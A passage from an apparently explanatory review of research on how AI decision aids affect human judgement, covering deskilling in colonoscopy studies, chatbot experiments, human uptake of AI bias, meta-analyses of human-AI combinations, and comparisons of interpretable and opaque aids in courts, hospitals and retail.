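The departments also differed in their tools and tasks. A radiologist can go back and inspect a suspicious spot on a lung scan, whereas an estimate of bone age is a single number that summarises a whole image. The lung tool may simply have been easier to question. The study followed how radiologists reached their judgements and did not measure whether those who questioned the AI made more accurate diagnoses.

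## Effects on judgement after the aid is removed

People who usually work with an AI sometimes have to work without it, as the Colorado screening teams did when their risk score was unavailable. They may then do worse than before they had the AI because they are out of practice, or better because they have learned from it. If the AI affects judgement only while it is in use, they should do as well as before. Any lasting effect would also matter for interpreting many trials, because people in the control group have often used the AI on other cases.

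### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the live picture. Because of a trial already under way there, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

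The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| | Before AI was introduced | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share with at least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 procedures.

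Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and so were less focused without it. If so, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In the later period, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI on than with it off, but still 3.1 points lower than before the centres had AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

A change in patients or working conditions could also explain the lower rate on days with AI. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If such a change had cut everyone's unaided rate to 21 percent, the AI would have raised it to about 25 percent, even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

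Conditions other than the use of AI also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies of the kind studied rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have risen less, since they were no longer screening, but the extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

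About two thirds of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so the fall could also reflect a seasonal change or a trend that had already begun.

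In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. They suggest that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. The journal's commentary, quoted by Scimex, was less cautious, calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

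### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

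| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

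Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Polish one, because its hospital had AI in only half its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so this doesn't rule out harm from the AI. Still, neither study reproduced the Polish result.

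### Three meanings of deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" for three different things:

- **Losing a skill:** an experienced doctor can no longer spot growths that they used to spot. Arnold and Sutton's theory of technology dominance predicted this kind of loss.
- **Never acquiring it:** a trainee who always has the AI never learns to search alone. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* calls such trainees "never-skilled".
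- **Trying less when help is expected:** the doctor still has the skill but searches less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected support from an AI.

The remedy for poorer judgement after an aid is removed depends on the cause. People who have lost a skill need practice, trainees who never acquired it need to learn it, and people who are trying less may only need to know that the aid is no longer available.

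Wang and Baiocchi's "skilling effect" compares people who have just lost an aid with people who never had one, and it would be negative in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers could randomly assign both trainees and experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months. Everyone would take a test without AI at the start and end. Before a randomly chosen half of the final tests, the researchers would say that an AI would check the answers afterwards, and before the rest they would say that nobody would.

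| | Compared with their own first test | Compared with people who never had AI | If they know no help is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Worse | Worse | Still worse |
| Never acquired it | No worse | Worse, because the others improved | Still worse |
| Trying less | Worse when they expect help | Worse when they expect help | The gap closes |

Retesting some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. None of the colonoscopy studies had a group of doctors who never used AI, and none varied whether doctors expected help. There is even less evidence on trainees. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes never-skilling as a risk model rather than a proven phenomenon.

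### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments that used school exercises instead of professional judgements. In one, 585 people first solved three easy fraction problems alone. They then did 11 more, either alone or with access to GPT-5, which would give the full answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

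In an experiment with fractions, people who had just lost the AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar experiment with reading questions, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. People who had used the AI also skipped 8 percent of the final reading questions, compared with 1 percent for the others. In the fractions experiment, the skip rates were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

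Participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot, so missed practice and lower effort are better explanations for the gap than lost skill. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people who have practised less also have more reason to skip a problem they find hard. Participants also had little reason to keep trying, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Nobody tested them again later, so it is unclear whether the gap lasted.

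How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the fractions experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first three problems, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences may explain the gap.

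### Learning an AI's bias

People can also learn an AI's errors and repeat them in their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An AI trained on these answers gave that answer 65 percent of the time.

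The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If 53 percent of the training answers are "sad" but the answers are otherwise random, the faces don't help predict them, so the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. The AI did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on such answers. When they trained it on correct answers with only 3 percent switched to "sad", it was no more biased than the data.

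New participants then judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw a partner's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured the first answers, so copying the partner would not count as bias. They also varied whether the partner's answers really came from an AI and what they told participants about the source.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Increase in "more sad" answers |
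|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants who knew they were interacting with an AI answered "more sad" in 51 percent of trials in the first block and 61 percent in the last. The AI influenced participants more than other people did, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because participants thought the answers came from an AI.

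In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Both before and after seeing the pictures, they chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share of white men among their choices rose from 32 to 38 percent. It did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

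Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which small errors escalate, but they tested only one cycle of it. They did not train a new AI on the more biased participants' judgements to see whether the bias kept growing. They also did not test how long the effects last. In the faces experiment, participants were still seeing the AI's answers between their own judgements, and in the picture experiment, participants were tested immediately after seeing the pictures.

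### Learning from an accurate AI

The same process can improve people's own judgements. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going right. They gave their estimate before seeing the answer from one of three algorithms: one that was always correct, one that was about 25 points too high on average, and one that was unbiased but noisy.

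People's average error fell from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 13.5 with the accurate algorithm and 14.4 with the noisy one. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but the difference between the two algorithms suggests people also learned from the correct answers. With the biased algorithm, their estimates rose by about 2 points, or 8 percent of the algorithm's bias. In a longer follow-up with only that algorithm, they rose by 5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

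The accurate algorithm was in effect an answer key, which few real AI systems can be. The task was also simple. Karelaia and Hogarth's review suggests that seeing the right answers may teach people much less when they have to combine several cues. The Kenyan clinicians, whose notes triggered fewer red alerts over time, may be a more realistic example of learning from an AI.

### When good advice comes before bad

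An AI that has been useful might also make people less critical of its next piece of advice. Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger tested this in a randomised trial, registered as *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) and marked as completed in November 2026. Participants with at least a year of leadership experience worked through three cases:

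- **Valuing a warehouse:** the seller's agent suggests $5.2 million, but recent sales of similar buildings imply $4.44 million.
- **Judging a job candidate:** only 1 percent of candidates are "elite", and a test identifies 95 percent of those but also passes 5 percent of the rest. A candidate who passes has about a 16 percent chance of being elite.
- **Continuing a project:** a company has spent $90 million on an AI model that a competitor has already beaten. Launching it would cost another $10 million and would probably lose money.

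In the treatment group, participants answered each case, then saw prewritten AI advice and could revise their answer. The advice was correct in the first two cases. In the third, the advice was to go ahead with the launch to protect the money already spent, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. The control group worked on the first two cases without AI and saw only the bad advice in the third. The main outcome is how far each group's answers moved towards that advice.

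The registry entry, last updated on 6 November, contains no results. If the treatment group moved further, that would show that good advice makes people more receptive to later advice from the same source. This might be rational, since the AI had been right twice, but participants could have found the mistake by reading the forecasts in front of them.

Participants' first answers to the third case measure unaided judgement, which the trial's main outcome does not. By then, the treatment group had read two warnings about common biases. If they chose the launch less often than the control group before seeing any advice on it, they may have learned something general from the earlier warnings. BIT found no such carry-over when it removed its AI and set new sunk-cost problems.

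Rønning planned for at least 200 leaders but recruited 102, with 53 in the treatment group and 49 in the control group. If about half of each group chose a given answer, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of roughly ±19 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a moderate effect.

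## Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Some of the experiments described so far found that people with an AI did better than either alone, but many did not. To find out what usually happens, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 (*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, 2024). They included only papers that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Many experiments tested several designs, which gave 370 results in all.

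On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The experiments measured accuracy, error or quality, so the averages don't show whether people used different cues or agreed with each other more.

### The choice of comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale with a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of participants' scores

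The measure g includes a small correction so that it doesn't overestimate the difference in experiments with few participants. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size g would be 1.4 compared with people alone, a large gain, and −0.4 compared with the AI alone, a modest loss.

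The supplement to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the averages for several comparisons.

| People with AI, compared with | All 370 results | AI stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

The main result is −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The interval for the comparison with AI alone includes zero.

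The right comparison depends on what an organisation could do instead of having people work with AI. The Colorado hotline could not legally let a score decide which families to investigate, so the gain over people alone is what matters there. For a company that could automate a task, the gain over AI alone also matters. Comparing with the better of people alone and AI alone assumes that the organisation knows which is better. If it doesn't, it might pick the worse one, which people with AI beat by an average of 1.14.

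The average gain of people with AI over people alone is probably somewhat overstated. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain were more likely to be published, and they did not adjust the average for this. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

Average performance can also hide the reason for involving a person. A referee argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare but serious errors. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 minor mistakes and 5 disastrous ones in 1,000 cases, while a person using it makes 70 minor mistakes and 1 disastrous one. The AI alone is more accurate, but if a disastrous mistake is 10 times as bad as a minor one, the person with AI does less harm. The meta-analysis can't show whether people catch such errors. In Microsoft's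 phishing experiment, seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts more likely to miss attacks it had wrongly cleared.

### When combining people and AI helped

The results varied widely. In 44 percent of the 315 results for decisions scored by accuracy, people working with AI were more accurate than either people or AI alone.

The clearest pattern was that people working with AI tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues also asked people to classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, while people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

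Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another explanation is that people who are worse at the task have less to add. The participants judging hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, little better than chance, so they had few good reasons to overrule the AI. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that synergy was almost impossible in a similar task.

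The type of task also mattered. When people working with AI chose between options or gave a number, the average effect was −0.27 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a piece of text, it was 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. MIT Sloan's press office wrote in *Humans and AI* (2024) that partnerships "showed much promise in creative tasks", but the gain on those tasks is not statistically significant, because it comes from only 34 results.

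The largest losses, averaging −1.08, were on tasks with purely numerical data, though only 24 results came from such tasks. This fits the older research, in which formulas did well when people had no information beyond what the formula used.

Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answers and showing its confidence, made no clear difference. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and showing confidence did not significantly change the result. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23.

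In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance:

- **Sorting images:** an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Together they were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI and 67 percent for people.
- **Assessing rehabilitation patients:** physiotherapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without the feedback and 75 percent for the therapists alone.
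- **Summarising posts:** people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

The average for these experiments was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Dividing the work is therefore a promising idea with very little evidence to support it, and this includes the separate roles Rajpurkar and Topol proposed for radiologists and AI.

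### Little opportunity to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examine the same 74 papers and argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after deciding. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, without practice or feedback.

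People learn little about how reliable an AI is from 30 cases, even with feedback. If an AI is right 75 percent of the time, someone who is told whether each of 30 answers was right can estimate its accuracy only to within about 15 percentage points, and will know even less about which kinds of case it gets wrong.

The table shows the average g compared with the better of the two, with 95 percent intervals. The averages differ slightly from those of Vaccaro and colleagues because Berger and colleagues used a different statistical method, which accounts for publication bias.

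| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no apparent difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right. Without feedback, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may make people more likely to accept it.

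Berger and colleagues stress that these results are correlational. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The pattern kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, but this can't rule out every alternative. The positive average for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and Berger and colleagues' supplement lists four papers that tested explanations and gave feedback.

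Other evidence on feedback is mixed. Feedback had no detectable effect on learning in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, and it did not correct the false beliefs of the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues. Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals about when to do so.

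The objection leaves the average of −0.23 intact, but means that it mostly describes people using an unfamiliar AI for the first time. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings. The objection matters most where people soon learn the outcome of their decisions, as with the Swedish radiologists' recalls for further tests, and less for bail, where judges never get such feedback on the people they detain.

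### When a worse decision is not a mistake

Researchers often explain losses by saying that people trusted the AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments can't support such explanations. Researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

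They illustrate this with an imagined experiment about booking flights. In a simplified version, participants lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or reject one that leaves on time. Participants know the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed.

Suppose an AI that is 80 percent accurate for both delayed and punctual flights predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80 percent and participants should not book. If only 10 percent are delayed, Bayes' rule puts the chance at 31 percent, so they should book despite the warning. Participants who don't know the overall rate can't tell which choice is better, and sensible people might guess differently. A researcher who says one of them ignored good advice is judging that person by information they didn't have.

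Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge them. Even when participants had enough information, it was sometimes wrong. The most common error was to tell them how accurate the AI had been on other cases when its accuracy was different on the cases they saw. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment on predicting students' grades had this problem.

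This criticism weakens claims about why people with AI did worse than the AI alone. An AI trained on thousands of past cases has in effect learned how common each outcome is, while a participant who sees 30 cases without feedback has not. Experienced professionals may already know this, so they might fall less far short of the AI in the same experiment. The criticism does not affect the measured differences in performance. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raised or lowered accuracy, even if participants knew too little to choose well.

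Nor does the criticism excuse mistakes that people could have caught by checking the answer themselves, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

### After the 2023 cutoff

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the results of people working with AI appear to improve over the years it covers. The average effect of working together, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

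That improvement seems to have come from later experiments using AIs that were weaker relative to the participants, and probably not from people getting better at using AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by almost the same amount in 2022 as in 2020, at 0.58 and 0.64, but their average performance relative to AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Researchers may have chosen tasks that were harder for the AI, which makes it easier for people to add something.

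AI alone now outperforms people on many more tasks than it did in 2023. The AI was stronger in 67 percent of the results in the meta-analysis. If that share rose to 90 percent and the averages for each group stayed the same, the overall average would fall from −0.23 to about −0.44, and the gain over people alone would rise from 0.64 to about 0.71.

The group averages might change, however. People who know that an AI is far better than they are could follow it every time, which would eliminate the loss. But if an AI is right 98 percent of the time, a person can improve on its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and can reduce it by much more by repeatedly overruling the AI.

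A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses software to find, select and add new studies. Its latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an average g of −0.35 and a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This loss is larger than in the earlier meta-analysis, as one would expect if AI now outperforms people more often, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the loss may not have grown. Automatic selection could introduce errors, though both effects have the same direction in the two meta-analyses.

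People can still improve on a language model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly alone, and with GPT-4o they did better than GPT-4o did by itself. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. The gap between GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, shrank when people worked with them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, clinicians with AI were less accurate than the AI alone. A current model would leave people fewer wrong answers to correct than GPT-4o did.

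These comparisons are harder to make for agents that carry out long tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. Some of an agent's effects also have no score that a meta-analysis could pool, such as its influence on the choices between defensible methods in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial.

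## Direct comparisons of AI with traditional decision aids

Many court "algorithms" are short point scores that a clerk could add up by hand, much like the actuarial tables of the last century. According to The Appeal's guide *Risk Assessment*, an assessment is "clinical" if it rests on an expert's judgement and "actuarial" if it comes from a statistical model. "Algorithmic" usually means an actuarial assessment in which a computer does the arithmetic.

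It is more useful to sort the tools by how many cues they use, whether users can see the weights, and whether people wrote the rules or a computer learned them from past cases. The table includes two hospital tools. Staff use the Modified Early Warning Score to spot patients who may be getting worse, and *MEWS++* describes the score's thresholds as hand-picked. The checklists in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) have at most six equally weighted rules so that staff can memorise them, but language-model agents built the checklists from data.

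| Tool | Cues | Are the weights visible? | Origin of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Early Warning Score | 5 signs, such as pulse | Yes | Written |
| Federal sentencing guidelines | Past convictions and details of the offence | Yes | Written |
| Public Safety Assessment | 9 facts about age, charge and record | Yes | Learned |
| Checklists built by agents | Up to 6 | Yes | Learned |
| COMPAS, a commercial court tool | Court records and a questionnaire | No | Learned |
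| Large Colorado county's child-protection score | Drawn from several hundred | No | Learned |
| AI Consult, the Kenyan clinics' assistant | Anything in the clinician's notes | No, but it gives reasons | Learned |

The Public Safety Assessment and the agents' checklists are both learned and readable, so they fit the definitions of both a predictive model and a traditional aid. A study that compares a hidden learned model with a visible written score changes several things at once and can't show which of them mattered.

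People can also misunderstand a score even when its weights are visible. American federal courts use a pretrial tool with five risk levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 percent of defendants in the top level are charged with a new offence while on release, but a judge might assume that level 5 means a risk of 80 to 100 percent.

### How much accuracy a short rule gives up

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) tested a method for making point scores from data. The method is to pick a few useful cues, fit a regression to them, then rescale the weights and round them to whole numbers. Suppose the regression gives three cues weights of 1.8, 1.0 and −0.5, and the largest weight allowed is 3. Multiplying each weight by 3/1.8 gives 3, 1.67 and −0.83, which round to 3, 2 and −1.

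The researchers tested short rules on 21 public datasets, on subjects such as credit and heart disease. With at most five cues, the rules ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87 percent of the time on average. Random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, did so 92 percent of the time using all the cues, which averaged 20 per dataset. Ordinary logistic regression with all the cues did about as well as the short rules. The short rules' disadvantage against random forests is modest but not trivial, because the random forests made nearly 40 percent fewer ranking errors.

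Jung and colleagues examined more than 100,000 bail cases and estimated that judges using a simple rule could detain a third fewer defendants while increasing the number who appeared in court. In an earlier version of the work, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), simple rules matched a sophisticated statistical model in these cases. The estimates depend on assumptions about what detained defendants would have done if released, although the researchers tested how much unrecorded facts could change the result.

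The 21 datasets exclude images, so the results offer little evidence about mammograms, where an AI can use patterns that nobody could list on a checklist. The results also show only how well the rules predict, and a judge who sees a rule's advice may not follow it. Medical comparisons often test only prediction too. For example, *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* compared a model's predictions for 100 sepsis patients with those of four physicians and several clinical scores, but did not test how physicians would decide with each aid.

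### The same prediction with visible or hidden weights

Few studies have compared decisions made with an AI aid to decisions that comparable people made with a traditional one. More have compared transparent models with opaque ones. The most careful of these is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018).

In their first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments from eight facts about each one. Most also saw a prediction from a model that used either two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The researchers built the models to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

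People who saw the two-feature model's weights were much better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed their model more closely.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Those with the visible two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average.

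A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results. In a third, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In a fourth, seeing the weights did make people worse at this, but not when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. This fits the researchers' explanation that the extra detail on the screen distracted people from the odd layout.

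In a small side experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights also began to make first estimates closer to its predictions, before they had seen the prediction for that apartment. They had probably learned the weights from earlier apartments. This agrees with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that people learn faster when they are told how cues relate to the outcome. A readable aid may therefore change how people weigh cues more easily than an opaque one, which could improve or worsen their judgement.

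### A sales average against machine learning

A field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, came closer to comparing a traditional aid with AI. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each store.

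Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two decision aids. For half the decisions, employees received a recommendation that was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the rest, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays. Employees accepted the model's advice more often. Even where the two aids were about equally good, employees did worse with the simple average because they overruled it, and stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

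In interviews, employees described making up stories about why the simple average was wrong, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting". However, employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this made them more willing to accept it. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of being able to see how an aid works.

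Other evidence is more favourable to openness. The business school IESE reports that managers at the fashion retailer Zara who had often overridden a pricing tool followed it more once they received clearer feedback on their revenue. That feedback covered results rather than the tool's weights. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* reports an experiment in which explaining an algorithm made employees use it more for decisions about people, but not for other decisions.

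### Alerts from written rules and from learned models

Hospitals have used both rule-based and machine-learning alerts for years, but studies have mostly tested them separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, pooled 36 studies of sepsis alerts. Patients' risk of death was 44 percent lower with machine-learning alerts than with usual care, and 27 percent lower with rule-based alerts. But only four of the studies used machine learning, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference between the two kinds of alert could easily be due to chance.

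Only one of the four studies was a randomised trial. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* reports that 6 of the trial's 67 patients with the alert died (9 percent), compared with 16 of the 75 without it (21 percent). There were too few deaths for a precise estimate. Most of the other evidence comes from non-randomised studies, which showed larger benefits than the randomised trials did.

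Comparing separate studies can be misleading, as two trials show. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an emergency department where a warning flag, which Zhang and colleagues class as rule-based, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert cut the median wait from 50 to 46 minutes. The older kind of alert saved about ten times as much time, but waits at the Thai hospital were already short, and the emergency department's system also notified a pharmacist.

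Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared a machine-learning system for catching dangerous prescriptions with its old rule-based one. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that the machine-learning system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, and that these were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If the last figure is per alert, the total number of changes would have fallen by about 90 percent, and the benefit would depend on how many of the lost changes mattered.

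Doctors may simply pay more attention to alerts when they get fewer of them. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a machine-learning system flagged 2.3 percent of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57 percent of the alerts. Other studies have found that doctors override 46 to 96 percent of rule-based alerts. The override rate was 73 percent in South Korean hospitals, which *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* attributes largely to alert fatigue. But doctors on one ward accepted only 43 percent of another machine-learning system's alerts, which is within the range for rule-based alerts.

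### Correcting for what a model leaves out

Users of an opaque score may have to guess which facts it already counts. The Douglas County workers guessed wrongly about parents' criminal records. Hidden weights therefore probably make it harder for users to combine the score correctly with what they know themselves.

The apartment experiments seem to contradict this, since showing people the model's weights did not help them and sometimes made them perform worse. But even when the weights were hidden, the screen showed which facts the model used. The two-fact model was also about as accurate as the eight-fact model, so people had little to gain by considering the other six facts. A better test would use a model that omits something important, as the Colorado scores omit the current allegation, and tell only some users about the omission. If those users did better, agencies could get much of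 the benefit by listing a model's inputs, without publishing its weights.

Being able to see how a tool weighs each fact can also matter to the person being judged. A Wisconsin court saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores before sentencing him, and he argued that he could not properly challenge a score whose workings were secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal, partly because he could dispute the facts used to calculate the score and present evidence that it was wrong about him. But he could not argue that a particular fact counted for too much, as a defendant can under the sentencing guidelines.

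### Checking an accurate aid

Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people will search less as an aid becomes more accurate. The radiologists' falling override rate fits this prediction, though it could also reflect justified trust.

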